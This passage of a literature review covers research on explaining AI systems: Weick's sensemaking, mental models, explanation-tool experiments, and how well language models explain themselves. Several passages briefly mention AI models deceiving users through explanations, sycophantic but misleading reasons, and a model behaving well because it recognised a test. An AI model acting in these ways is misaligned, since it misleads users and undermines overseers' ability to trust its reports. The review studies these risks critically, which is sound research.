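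Kaur and colleagues argue that this is still not enough. The charts do not show the doctor that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model learned from few patients of this kind, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. The patient, who may have looked up the symptoms online, does not learn why their fear of some other disease is unwarranted.

In their view, current methods will always fall short because researchers focus on improving the explanation rather than on how people make sense of it. They claim that sensemaking "subsumes interpretability". Both involve understanding an outcome, but sensemaking also covers the person's identity, surroundings, colleagues and past experience.

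The example supports a weaker claim. Some of the missing information, such as the small number of similar patients in the training data, is about the model, and a better explanation could include it. But the nurses' observations are about the patient, and the doctor would need them just as much to make a diagnosis if the software did not exist.

### Seven claims about explanations

| Property | Weick's idea | Claim about AI explanations |
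|---|---|---|
| Identity | people interpret events in ways that protect their view of themselves | people accept the explanations that support their identity |
| Retrospection | people find meaning by looking back on experience | explanations harm sensemaking if they arrive before people have thought about the output |
| Enactment | people create part of the situation they face | the order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
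| Social context | other people, present or imagined, influence what a person concludes | an explanation's effectiveness depends on the social setting |
| Ongoing activity | sensemaking never stops, and interruptions bring emotion into it | the emotion an interruption causes can change what people understand |
| Extracted cues | people build a whole account from a few details | highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings |
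| Plausibility over accuracy | people need an account that is good enough to act on | people who have plausible explanations tend not to look for the accurate one |

Kaur and colleagues illustrate each claim with a short scenario, sometimes based on real events. For social context, they use a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that Americans developed with American data and that ran into trouble in Thailand. Patients there were used to waiting weeks for a result, so when the system referred them to a specialist on the same day, some might not have set aside time to travel to another city. Explaining how the model analyzed the photograph of the eye would not have helped with this problem.

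The scenarios illustrate the claims but are not evidence for them, and the paper says the systems may have behaved as they did for other reasons.

**Identity.** In this scenario, a social media platform's model removes posts by Sharon, a conservative who opposes COVID-19 vaccination, and Avery, a doctor who posts about its benefits and rare side effects. Sharon learns that the model considered the type of content, the topic, her previously flagged posts and her predicted political affiliation. Kaur and colleagues expect her to settle on political affiliation as the reason and look no further, because this explanation doesn't threaten her identity. Avery, who wants to think of themselves as a competent doctor sharing useful facts, may decide that a graphic image caused the removal.

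The claim is plausible but hard to test, because almost any choice of explanation can look flattering afterwards. If Sharon had blamed her previously flagged posts, someone could say she saw herself as a rebel. To test the claim, researchers would need to decide in advance which explanation supports each person's identity, then see which one the person remembers.

**Retrospection.** Suppose a radiologist uses software that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and provides a saliency map with each result. The map highlights parts of the lungs, but also the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The model has learned to use these markers because they happened to correlate with the diagnosis in its training data. Kaur and colleagues argue that if the map appears immediately, the radiologist has no need to think about what the model might be doing and can easily make up a story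 that fits the map. It would be better to ask the radiologist what the explanation could be before showing the map.

Dodge and colleagues' after-action review, in which people predicted an AI's move before discussing it, gives this advice some support. But Weick uses "retrospection" more broadly, to include how people justify what they have already done, and Kaur and colleagues themselves mention that it makes people prone to hindsight bias. A radiologist who has had time to form a theory may simply use the saliency map to confirm it. The delay probably helps only if the radiologist has to commit to a prediction that the map could contradict.

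Weick gives several reasons why people settle for plausible accounts over accurate ones. They cannot take in all the available information, so they filter it. The situation keeps changing while they deliberate. They also cannot tell whether their perceptions are accurate until after they have acted. In the meantime, they need a good story that fits the facts and their past experience.

The radiologist may therefore see the highlighted lungs, think that this is where COVID-19 would show, and accept the result. If the map also highlights the edges of the image near the shoulders, which is suspicious, the radiologist might explain this away by supposing that the patient coughed and moved during the X-ray. This explanation fits everything on the screen but is wrong about what the model is doing.

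### Advice from high-reliability organisations

To counter these tendencies, Kaur and colleagues turn to research by Weick and others on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work but have avoided catastrophes. Examples include air traffic control systems, nuclear power plants and naval aircraft carriers. Researchers have repeatedly found five principles in them, which Kaur and colleagues use as a guide for designing AI systems. Applied to the hospital's software, their suggestions look like this:

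| Principle | What people in these organisations do | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | look out for even the smallest failures | show which inputs mattered least and when the model is unsure |
| Reluctance to simplify | treat each failure as unique | show patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses |
| Sensitivity to operations | keep track of systems that change and affect one another | show how a change in the inputs would alter the diagnosis |
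| Commitment to resilience | train for emergencies in varied teams | have each member of the care team review the diagnosis alone before they discuss it |
| Deference to expertise | listen to the people closest to the work, whatever their rank | let staff at any level report failures, and ask why a doctor disregarded a prediction |

Some of these suggestions involve what Kaur and colleagues call seamful design, which deliberately leaves some of a system's complications visible. Most software designers try to hide such complications so that people can work without effort, but Kaur and colleagues think effortless use encourages people to accept an AI's output without thinking.

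The list is sensible, and several items would help a doctor discover that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing how the model works. Organisations without catastrophes follow these principles, but that does not show that the principles prevented catastrophes, because less fortunate organisations may have followed them too. The suggestions also take time, and the hurried breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed could have made little use of similar cases and a team discussion.

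### Data scientists who explained away a fault

Most evidence on how people use explanation tools comes from data scientists, who should find these tools easier to use than doctors do. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. The researchers then planted such problems in US census data, gave 11 other data scientists the data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and watched them explore.

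Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart of the curves shows the model itself. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complicated model. In one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. The charts showed a jump in predicted income at that age.

Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One who had seen the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. This fits the claim about social context, though the researchers did not vary how popular a tool seemed.

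In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use. One of them wrote that the result "makes actual sense". Fewer than 6 percent of participants could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts represented.

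In the study, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues also concluded from participants' written answers that those with at least partly accurate mental models of the tools made more careful decisions. The researchers could not tell whether people would have done better without the tools, since every participant had one.

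### An experiment with a group that had no tools

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing comparison in an experiment based on bounded rationality, the theory that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of their time, information and mental capacity. These limits can lead people to satisfice, which means choosing the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing all the options. A hungry person might order the most popular dish in a delivery app without reading the rest of the menu.

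The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned 119 people with experience in machine learning to five groups. All worked with the same kind of census data in an online notebook where they could run code. The control group had an ordinary model and no explanation tool. Two groups had static charts, one from an additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let participants change inputs, compare people and explore the data.

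Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions. One asked what the model had predicted for one person and why. The correct answer was that it had predicted a high income because the inputs that raised the estimate outweighed those that lowered it. One wrong option matched the most eye-catching bar on the chart, and another used the fact that the person had never married to appeal to common beliefs about income.

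| Group | Time | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 min | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Static charts, additive model | 3.9 min | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Static charts, SHAP | 4.6 min | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Interactive, additive model | 3.3 min | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| Interactive, SHAP | 4.6 min | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with static charts took about a fifth of the control group's time and were 17 percentage points less accurate, which the paper reports as 17 percent. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people spend longer and answer more accurately than the control group, but neither happened. Using these tools took as much effort as working without a tool, and their users were as quick and as inaccurate as people with static charts. One participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

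The tool users scored barely better than chance. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone who answered at random would get 40 percent. Some may have rushed because everyone who finished received the same $25 gift card. But the control group took more care for the same pay, so the tools probably made it easier to rush.

The control group also had access to explanations. Its members could write code to produce charts, and some of the hints contained explanations or instructions for producing them. They read more documentation and wrote more code than the other participants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people learn more when they have to work for an explanation than that they are better off without one.

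### What the experiment says about mental models

Kaur and colleagues also asked participants what their setup could do, such as whether it could explain individual predictions, and used the answers to score the accuracy of each person's mental model of the setup. In an exploratory analysis, neither this score nor prior experience was related to whether people satisficed. People with more accurate mental models were only slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that the chart suggested. The correlation was −0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation.

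This seems to conflict with the 2020 study, where people with accurate mental models tended to make careful decisions. But the two studies measured different things. The 2020 study relied on what people wrote about the charts, while in the later one, they chose the setup's capabilities from a list. Someone can know that a tool explains individual predictions and still not read the explanation.

The finding also concerns people's mental model of the tool, not of the AI model it explains. It weakens the DARPA scheme's assumption that a better mental model will lead to better performance, because a mental model can only help if people use it. It does not show that understanding an AI is useless.

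People who doubted their own answers, or who thought the data contained errors, tended to be more accurate. This matches the advice to make users sceptical, but the doubt may not have caused the accuracy, because someone who studies the data closely is likely to find errors and lose confidence.

### Which of the seven claims the experiment tests

The experiment was designed to test bounded rationality, so it is relevant to Weick's properties only where the two theories overlap. The closest match is plausibility over accuracy. Tool users chose plausible answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in the control group, but random answers would also have been plausible 60 percent of the time because three of the five options were plausible. The results show that tool users often missed the best answer, but not that plausibility drew them away from it. Better evidence that it did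 is that their plausible mistakes were mostly the ones the charts suggested.

The evidence for retrospection is indirect. The control group had to think about the model before it had any charts, and it did better. But it also wrote code, took longer and had different materials. A direct test would give two groups the same chart but make one group wait, or predict what the chart will show, before seeing it.

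The attraction of the eye-catching bars also relates to extracted cues, though the experiment did not vary which part of a chart stood out. Nor did it test the claims about identity, social context, the order of explanations or emotional interruptions, which include most of what Weick adds to bounded rationality. A theory of limited time and attention can explain why a data scientist glances at a chart and moves on, but it would not predict that Sharon and Avery take different things from the same explanation.

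The results also raise a problem for the advice to use seamful design, which gives people more details and control, because the interactive tools did this without any benefit. Kaur and colleagues suggest aiming for an intermediate level of effort, like that of the control group, where people have to do some work but do not give up. They have not tested a tool designed this way.

### Explanation as a joint process

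After reviewing 114 papers on explainable AI, Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025) argue in *Clarity in Complexity* that explainability is a process rather than a property of a model. In this process, interacting with the AI enables users to interpret its explanations. Both the AI and its users contribute information, so they construct the meaning together.

They criticise earlier work on sensemaking for leaving out the AI's role. An AI could build several models of a situation and look for inconsistencies between them, or learn from past exchanges what a user wants to know. It could also present evidence against its own conclusion. For example, software that diagnoses pneumonia could point out that the patient has no fever, which would give the doctor a reason to question the diagnosis.

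These are reasonable features, but "sensemaking" is a loose use of Weick's term here. A program can check its models for inconsistencies without having a self-image to protect or past actions to justify. The definition also describes how people come to understand "AI explanations" without specifying what makes something an explanation.

Joint construction does not guarantee a correct result either. If the radiologist suggested that the patient had coughed, and the software's response agreed, they would have jointly built a false explanation. Gagnon and colleagues offer no data from users and acknowledge that people with different backgrounds may interpret the same information differently. *GFGE* (2026) makes a similar point about analysts, who interpret the evidence through one frame and give their account to someone who interprets it through another.

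### Three mental models instead of one

Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, combine Weick's theory with research on mental models. They use sensemaking to explain how people's mental models change as they work with an AI, and argue that people need three of them:

| Mental model | What it covers | What should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | the task and what the data mean in the real world | context about the data, such as typical patterns |
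| Information processing | how the AI turns inputs into recommendations | transparency about the AI's reasoning |
| Complementarity awareness | when to trust oneself and when to trust the AI | feedback on one's own performance and the AI's |

In their example, an engineer monitors a factory with an AI that flags anomalies. When the AI raises an alert, she knows it has reacted to a sudden fall in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She also knows that this pattern usually means somebody has opened the windows in winter, which does not affect the product. She knows she is better than the AI at judging such cases, so she dismisses the alert.

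The example shows why explaining the AI may not be enough. The engineer would learn about the temperature from a perfect account of the AI's calculations, but not about the windows or whether she is usually right when she overrules it.

Unlike definitions based on congruence between a user's mental model and the AI, the framework separates the user's model of the AI from her model of the domain, so congruence can be a goal for one and not the other. The engineer's model of how the AI works should match the AI as closely as her task requires, while her beliefs about the factory should remain her own. Holstein and Satzger worry that people who work with an AI for a long time will start to think like it and lose the knowledge that made them useful, but this danger applies only to the domain model.

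Holstein and Satzger derive three propositions for future experiments, one for each row of the table. In each, they predict that the support in the last column will improve the corresponding mental model and thereby the joint performance of the human and AI. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt the second proposition, because its participants received plenty of transparency and answered less accurately. It is not a direct test, because they were examining a model rather than making decisions with one. Holstein and Satzger accept that misleading explanations can damage mental models.

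### Whether a habit can be a standard

Weick describes how people settle for plausible accounts, but a plausible account is not necessarily a good explanation. If a definition counted an explanation as successful once the explainee had made sense of the output, the radiologist's story about the cough would qualify, and so would the data scientist's judgment that the jump in income at 38 was sensible.

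Kaur and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but their design advice suggests a reply. The advice treats the habit as a risk and recommends that systems interrupt people who are satisfied too soon and show them counterexamples or colleagues' opinions. On this reading, Weick's theory describes how people go wrong, and high-reliability organisations show how to prevent it.

Weick's later essay supports this reading. He discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened after people at NASA had come to see anomalies as routine. He recommends that people both believe and doubt their past experience, as firefighters do when fighting a wildfire. They post lookouts because they think they know how the fire will behave, and plan at least two escape routes because they may be wrong. Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford makes the same point in Butcher's *Karl Weick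 Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, an article published after Weick's death in 2026. She says that people in ambiguous situations need plausible accounts to keep acting, but that those accounts "must remain open to revision".

This is a good defense of the advice, but it undermines the claim that sensemaking subsumes interpretability. The radiologist could revise the story about the cough and arrive at another false one. We know both are false only because researchers examined the model and found that it uses the markers on the X-ray. People who are open to revising their stories are more likely to notice such evidence, but somebody still has to produce it. Interpretability therefore needs a standard of accuracy that Weick's theory does not supply.

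*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes systems that prioritize interpretive sensemaking, because users wanted help formulating and justifying their decisions more than they wanted to know which inputs mattered. Helping users justify a decision is risky if the decision is bad. However, when such a system explains another AI's output, the proposal leaves validation to conventional explanation methods.

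Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, takes from Weick the view that an account should be plausible and guide effective action, and tries to test explanations against this standard by measuring whether they improve predictions. One language model writes explanations of patterns in data, a second uses them to predict outcomes such as which customers will leave, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions do not fit together. In Li's experiments, predictions improved, and more faithful explanations helped more.

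Li's test would reject a merely comforting story, because such a story would not help anyone predict the next case. But Li defines faithfulness as agreement with the real patterns in the data, so an explanation could pass the test while misdescribing a particular hospital's model. The test also uses a second language model in place of a person. An explanation that improves this second model's predictions might mean nothing to a doctor, whose sensemaking was the reason for turning to Weick.

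## Explanations that language models fit to a user's mental model

A language model can also write explanations for a particular audience, if researchers first find out how that audience thinks. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this called MIND-X. They treat an explanation as a resource for sensemaking rather than a way of exposing a system's internals. They consider faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of an output.

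### Explaining why a review looks fake

Naveed and colleagues tried the procedure on software that detects fake product reviews:

| Step in MIND-X | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the classifier | used ChatGPT 5.0 to label reviews as real or fake |
| 2. Find out how users think about the task | interviewed 10 people |
| 3. Turn the result into reasons that users recognise | wrote a prompt based on the interviews |
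| 4. Set goals for the explanation | chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, help with decisions, and persuasiveness |
| 5. Adapt the explanation to its audience | wrote a second prompt for online shoppers in a hurry |
| 6. Test it on people | asked 166 people to compare it with word highlighting |

The mental model in step 2 is about fake reviews rather than the classifier, so it would be a domain model in Holstein and Satzger's scheme. MIND-X therefore explains the AI in terms of what people already believe about reviews.

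The 10 interviewees, who all had university degrees, thought aloud while judging real and fake reviews. They relied on cues like these:

| | Seems real | Seems fake |
|---|---|---|
| Language | short and plain | long and elaborate |
| Opinion | mentions good and bad points | praises everything |
| Emotion | natural excitement, even with repeated words | exaggerated enthusiasm |
| Purpose | shares an experience | keeps urging people to buy |
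| Photos | casual | polished, as if from a studio |
| Story | consistent and about the product | contradictory or off the subject |

Some of these cues had misled them. One interviewee had learned that fake reviews are not always long and polished, and had also mistaken a fake review for a real one because its English seemed too plain and repetitive for anyone to have paid for it.

The researchers first prompted ChatGPT to classify the review and then discuss at least two or three cues. For each cue, ChatGPT had to describe what it had noticed, how a person would interpret the cue, and why the cue influenced the classification. In a second prompt, the researchers supplied this output without the review and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". One resulting explanation mentioned that the reviewer had bought the same product as a daughter's Christmas present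 and a son's birthday present. It also mentioned repetitive praise and awkward grammar.

These are good reasons to doubt the review, but they may not be why ChatGPT labelled it fake. The prompt included an instruction to base the judgment on such cues, so they could well have influenced the label. However, ChatGPT gave its verdict before its reasons, and Naveed and colleagues state that they were not trying to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. They could have tested one of the reasons by changing the review so that both presents were for the daughter at Christmas, then seeing whether ChatGPT still called it fake.

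### What the comparison measured

Each of the 166 participants saw six reviews. Each review came with ChatGPT's explanation and a copy with the words that had mattered most to a classifier highlighted. Participants compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (ChatGPT's sentences much better). The effect size here is the average rating divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

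| Quality | Average rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Participants clearly preferred the sentences, although a few liked highlighting for its speed and several suggested combining the two. But every outcome in the table is self-reported. Nobody tested whether participants became better at spotting fake reviews or predicting the classifier, and Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess faithfulness. Participants even rated which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, though they could not know how either AI had made its decision.

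The six ratings in the table mostly reflect one strong general preference. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and only mental effort was clearly distinct from the rest.

This preference may have had nothing to do with mental models. The highlighting came from a different classifier, so participants were comparing two AIs as well as two kinds of explanation. More importantly, no participant saw a ChatGPT explanation written without the interviewees' cues. People may have preferred sentences to coloured words, in which case the interviews added nothing. ChatGPT had also classified all the reviews correctly, so the study did not test whether its convincing explanations would lead people to accept a wrong answer.

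### A model that teaches people about itself

MIND-X collects people's beliefs once and writes them into a prompt. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that a language model work out what each user understands during a conversation. It defines agentic interpretability as a method that "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". The language model has to build and use a mental model of the user to help the user build a better mental model of the language model.

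The machine's "mental model" of a user can be very simple. If a user says they know nothing about gravitational waves, the language model can take this into account because the remark is still in the conversation. A more elaborate system might keep an explicit chart of what the user understands and what confuses them.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which open the black box without the model's cooperation. These usually produce something that people can share and criticise, such as highlighted pixels or a description of an internal mechanism. Conversation might be better for teaching people new concepts. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero, and Kim and colleagues imagine a version of it that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and set puzzles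 just beyond the player's ability.

The paper presents this as a research direction and reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviours and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead the user, so they think inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They also acknowledge that evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, and two users will have different conversations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

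Kim and colleagues also accept that language models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes badly. For example, a model that handles long documents poorly may be unable to report this. They hope that the user and the model can discover such weaknesses and strengths together by trying out cases. But the model's limited understanding of itself is a serious problem for a method in which it teaches the user, because adapting an explanation to the user does not help if the model is wrong about its own behavior.

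### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Researchers can test how well language models explain themselves by checking whether the explanations help people predict what the models will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of simulation to explanations that models write in ordinary language, and called the result counterfactual simulatability.

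In their main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes to the same question about pork belly, but it answers no. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it gives the reader a false mental model of GPT-4.

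To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. They then asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one, and compared these predictions with the model's actual answers:

```
precision   =  correct predictions ÷ questions for which the
               explanation implies an answer

generality  =  1 − average similarity between those questions
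```

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83 percent. Its generality is higher when the questions it covers are more varied, because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question teaches people little.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanation. People's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with one another, so disagreement among raters cannot fully account for the near-zero correlation with precision. Training a model to write explanations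 that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

The 2023 results have no baseline, since some of these predictions would have been correct without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

```
              accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it
gain   =   ---------------------------------------------------
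                      1 − accuracy without it
```

The gain from explanations is the percentage by which they reduce prediction errors. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, errors fall from 20 to 14 percent, a gain of 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by about 4 to 11 percentage points, for gains of 11 to 37 percent.

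But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to make the car swerve. Gains were much smaller on moral dilemmas like this one (6 percent) than on diabetes (43 percent).

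### What happens when people make the predictions

Mayne and colleagues did not use human predictors. Results were much weaker in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

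Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on which model was predicting. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. This is a problem for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that language models could stand in for users while researchers develop new methods. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but they had asked the narrower question of what an explanation logically implies.

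Yes-or-no answers are also unusually easy to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to longer outputs such as news summaries. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony to mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording.

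### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and tested what caused it. In one case, the language model Gemma was explaining a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

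Two models trained on thousands of such experiments learned to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also improved on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data, but did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without any special training. Models were also trained to write free-form explanations. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

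Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that Qwen3-8B explained itself better than other models did, in a test of how changes to its internal activity would affect its output. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. These studies used different tasks, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. Even the favourable results suggest only a modest advantage for using a model as its own teacher.

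Explanations also need to stay accurate when a model's behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then compared its new explanations with both its original and current behaviour. The explanations followed the changes in behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same.

### When a false explanation agrees with the user

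None of these prediction tests used explanations fitted to what a particular user already believed. Such explanations could help or harm the user, because a system that detects a false belief can correct it, as a teacher might, or agree with it, as a salesman might.

In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that explanations of language models must be faithful, complete and suited to the user's mental model. In their account, a faithful explanation leads to understanding if it matches what the user believes or if the user changes their mind to fit it. A user who refuses to change their mind starts to rationalise, inventing reasons for what the model does. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous if it changes the user's mind, but does less harm if the user is sceptical.

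Their scheme does not clearly cover an unfaithful explanation that matches what the user already believes. Tailoring makes this case more likely. Suppose a shopper thinks that fake reviews are long and polished, and a classifier flags a long review because of one phrase that often appears in fakes. If the explanation given is the review's length and polish, the shopper has no reason to be sceptical. They now have a false belief about the classifier and more confidence in a poor method of spotting fakes, so the next short, plain fake may fool them.

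Model reconciliation also starts from an estimate of what the user believes, but its rules exclude false corrections, even when a lie would satisfy the user in fewer words. A language model following MIND-X's prompts has no such rule and is instructed to be convincing. Weick observed that people tend to settle for a plausible account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models may already give coherent but misleading reasons because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

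Naveed and colleagues recognise much of this danger. They describe a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and intelligible ones that may have little connection to what the model did. The tension is real, but their experiment does not show that people must choose between faithfulness and intelligibility. An explanation can use familiar words and leave out what the user already knows while remaining faithful. Tailoring becomes a problem when the user's beliefs determine which reasons the system gives, whether or not those reasons affected the output.

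### Checking a tailored explanation

Naveed and colleagues propose judging explanations on both "model-fit" and "world-fit". An explanation has good model-fit if it lets people understand and check the system's decision procedure, and good world-fit if it connects the decision to evidence they can assess for themselves. The contradiction about the two presents has good world-fit, because any shopper can see why it is suspicious. To test its model-fit, researchers would have to remove the contradiction and run the classifier again.

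Users who test an explanation by changing the prompt should run each version more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt in their evaluation data.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether users can predict the model's behaviour in new cases after a conversation with it. They also want the model to write a summary of the conversation that other people can check. This would make the explanation easier to criticise, although the summary could repeat any mistakes in the explanation. For models that might deceive, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal activity. A model that made up its reasons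 would then have to keep them consistent with what the researchers observed.

Access to a model's internal activity does not guarantee better predictions of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools for reading this activity, and none improved its predictions. One tool's output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for fewer than 1 percent of the changes that mattered. The study did not directly test open-model surgery, because the tools could read the activity but not alter it.

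A test of tailoring alone would keep the review and the classifier the same and change only what the system knows about the user. Suppose the system tells one shopper that the review's length decided the classification and tells another that the studio photos did. Both may have contributed, but they cannot both have been decisive. Shortening the review or removing the photos would show which claim was wrong.

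Researchers can do this only when they can change the input and rerun the system. Karvonen and colleagues note that explanations are most valuable when this check is impossible, for example when someone wants to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. They argue that researchers should still test explanation methods on questions with known answers, because a method that fails on those is less likely to work on questions that can't be checked.

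## Objections to building the definition on mental models

Researchers can test whether an explanation changed people's predictions by asking questions with known answers. Those who define explanation through mental models also want to infer from the answers what people now believe about the system. Critics questioned this inference long before anyone applied it to AI.

### A term that can cover all knowledge

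In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed research on mental models by cognitive psychologists and by engineers who studied how people steer ships and run process plants. They found surprisingly few definitions. Some engineers used mental models to explain every part of an operator's job, from choosing control actions to understanding unexpected events. Rouse and Morris warned that if a mental model is simply whatever a person knows about a system, researchers can conclude only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

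They proposed a narrower definition, in which a mental model is the mechanism that lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this definition still did not fully separate mental models from knowledge, and that the concept's value might be marginal.

Forty years later, it is no clearer what counts as a mental model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that covers "all forms of mental representation, general or specific, from any domain". *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) applies the term to people's ideas about an AI's mental capacities and about whether it is a tool or a companion. Such ideas may well affect how people treat a chatbot, but a person could hold them without being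 able to predict any of its answers.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated one system, while others looked for people's theories about a whole class of systems. Researchers have traditionally distinguished functional mental models from structural ones, but the review also found studies that framed AI systems through analogies or in human terms. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read but careless intern has such a mental model, which would score badly on a test about either the system's behaviour or its parts.

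The review also found that researchers' methods depended more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on a theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. If one team uses a card sort and another uses a prediction test, each following the custom of its community, both may report that an explanation improved people's mental models though they measured different things. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately.

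Sanchez is helping to organise the 2027 workshop on the subject. In the call for papers, Sanchez and colleagues ask whether results from different elicitation methods are meaningfully comparable, and whether designers could get the same insights without mental models. In one planned exercise, pairs of participants will choose among several methods to elicit each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator.

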